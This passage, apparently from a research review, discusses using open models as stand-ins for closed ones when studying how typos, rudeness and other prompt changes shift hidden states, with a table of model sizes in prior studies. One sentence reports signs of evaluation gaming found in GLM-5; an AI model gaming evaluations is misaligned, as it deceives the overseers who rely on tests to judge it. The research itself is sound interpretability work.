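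Researchers can use an open model as a stand-in for the closed one by sending the same prompts to both and reading the open model's hidden states. This can suggest an explanation for the closed model's behavior, but it can't confirm that the closed model works the same way, because the two may differ in tokenizer, training and size. Even two open models of similar size often differ. In Mishra and colleagues' physics problems, the sets that were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and for Llama-3.1-8B overlapped only partly, with 25 sets in common compared with about 16 expected by chance.

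A stand-in would be more convincing if its hidden-state shifts predicted which prompts changed the closed model's answer, and did so better than simple features such as typo count or prompt length. The shifts would then be useful for forecasting, though both models might still be affected by the same difficult prompts for different reasons.

### How large the studied models were

Most of the evidence about internal changes comes from small models:

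| Study | Change to the prompt | Largest model measured internally |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Typos, random tokens, shuffling | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Polite, random and toxic words | 2 billion |
| Jain and colleagues | Typos, retokenization | 7 billion |
| Lee and Lee | Korean typos | 7.8 billion |
| David and colleagues | Typos | 8 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ambiguous questions | About 8 billion |
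| Tsuji and colleagues | Typos | 32 billion |
| Garg and Beck | Replaced words, shuffled letters | 32 billion |
| *TokDrift* | Edits to code | 32 billion |

Kimi-K2.5 is about 30 times as large as the biggest of these. Some of the results change with model size, though size alone doesn't determine how a model handles a typo. For example, splitting words into single characters harmed Qwen3-32B far less than Qwen3-0.6B. If that trend continues, typos should harm the answers of the largest models even less. Their hidden states may still move just as much, because a model can clearly encode a misspelling and still answer correctly.

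Findings about model internals may also fail to carry over to larger models. vLLM-Lens was built partly because other researchers had found signs of evaluation gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, but not in smaller models. It is unknown whether the response to typos or rudeness also changes with model size.

For open models, closing this gap now mostly takes effort and money. The rotation experiment by David and colleagues needs only the residual stream at a few layers, which vLLM-Lens can read from a trillion-parameter model. Only the companies that run the strongest commercial systems can make the same measurement on them.
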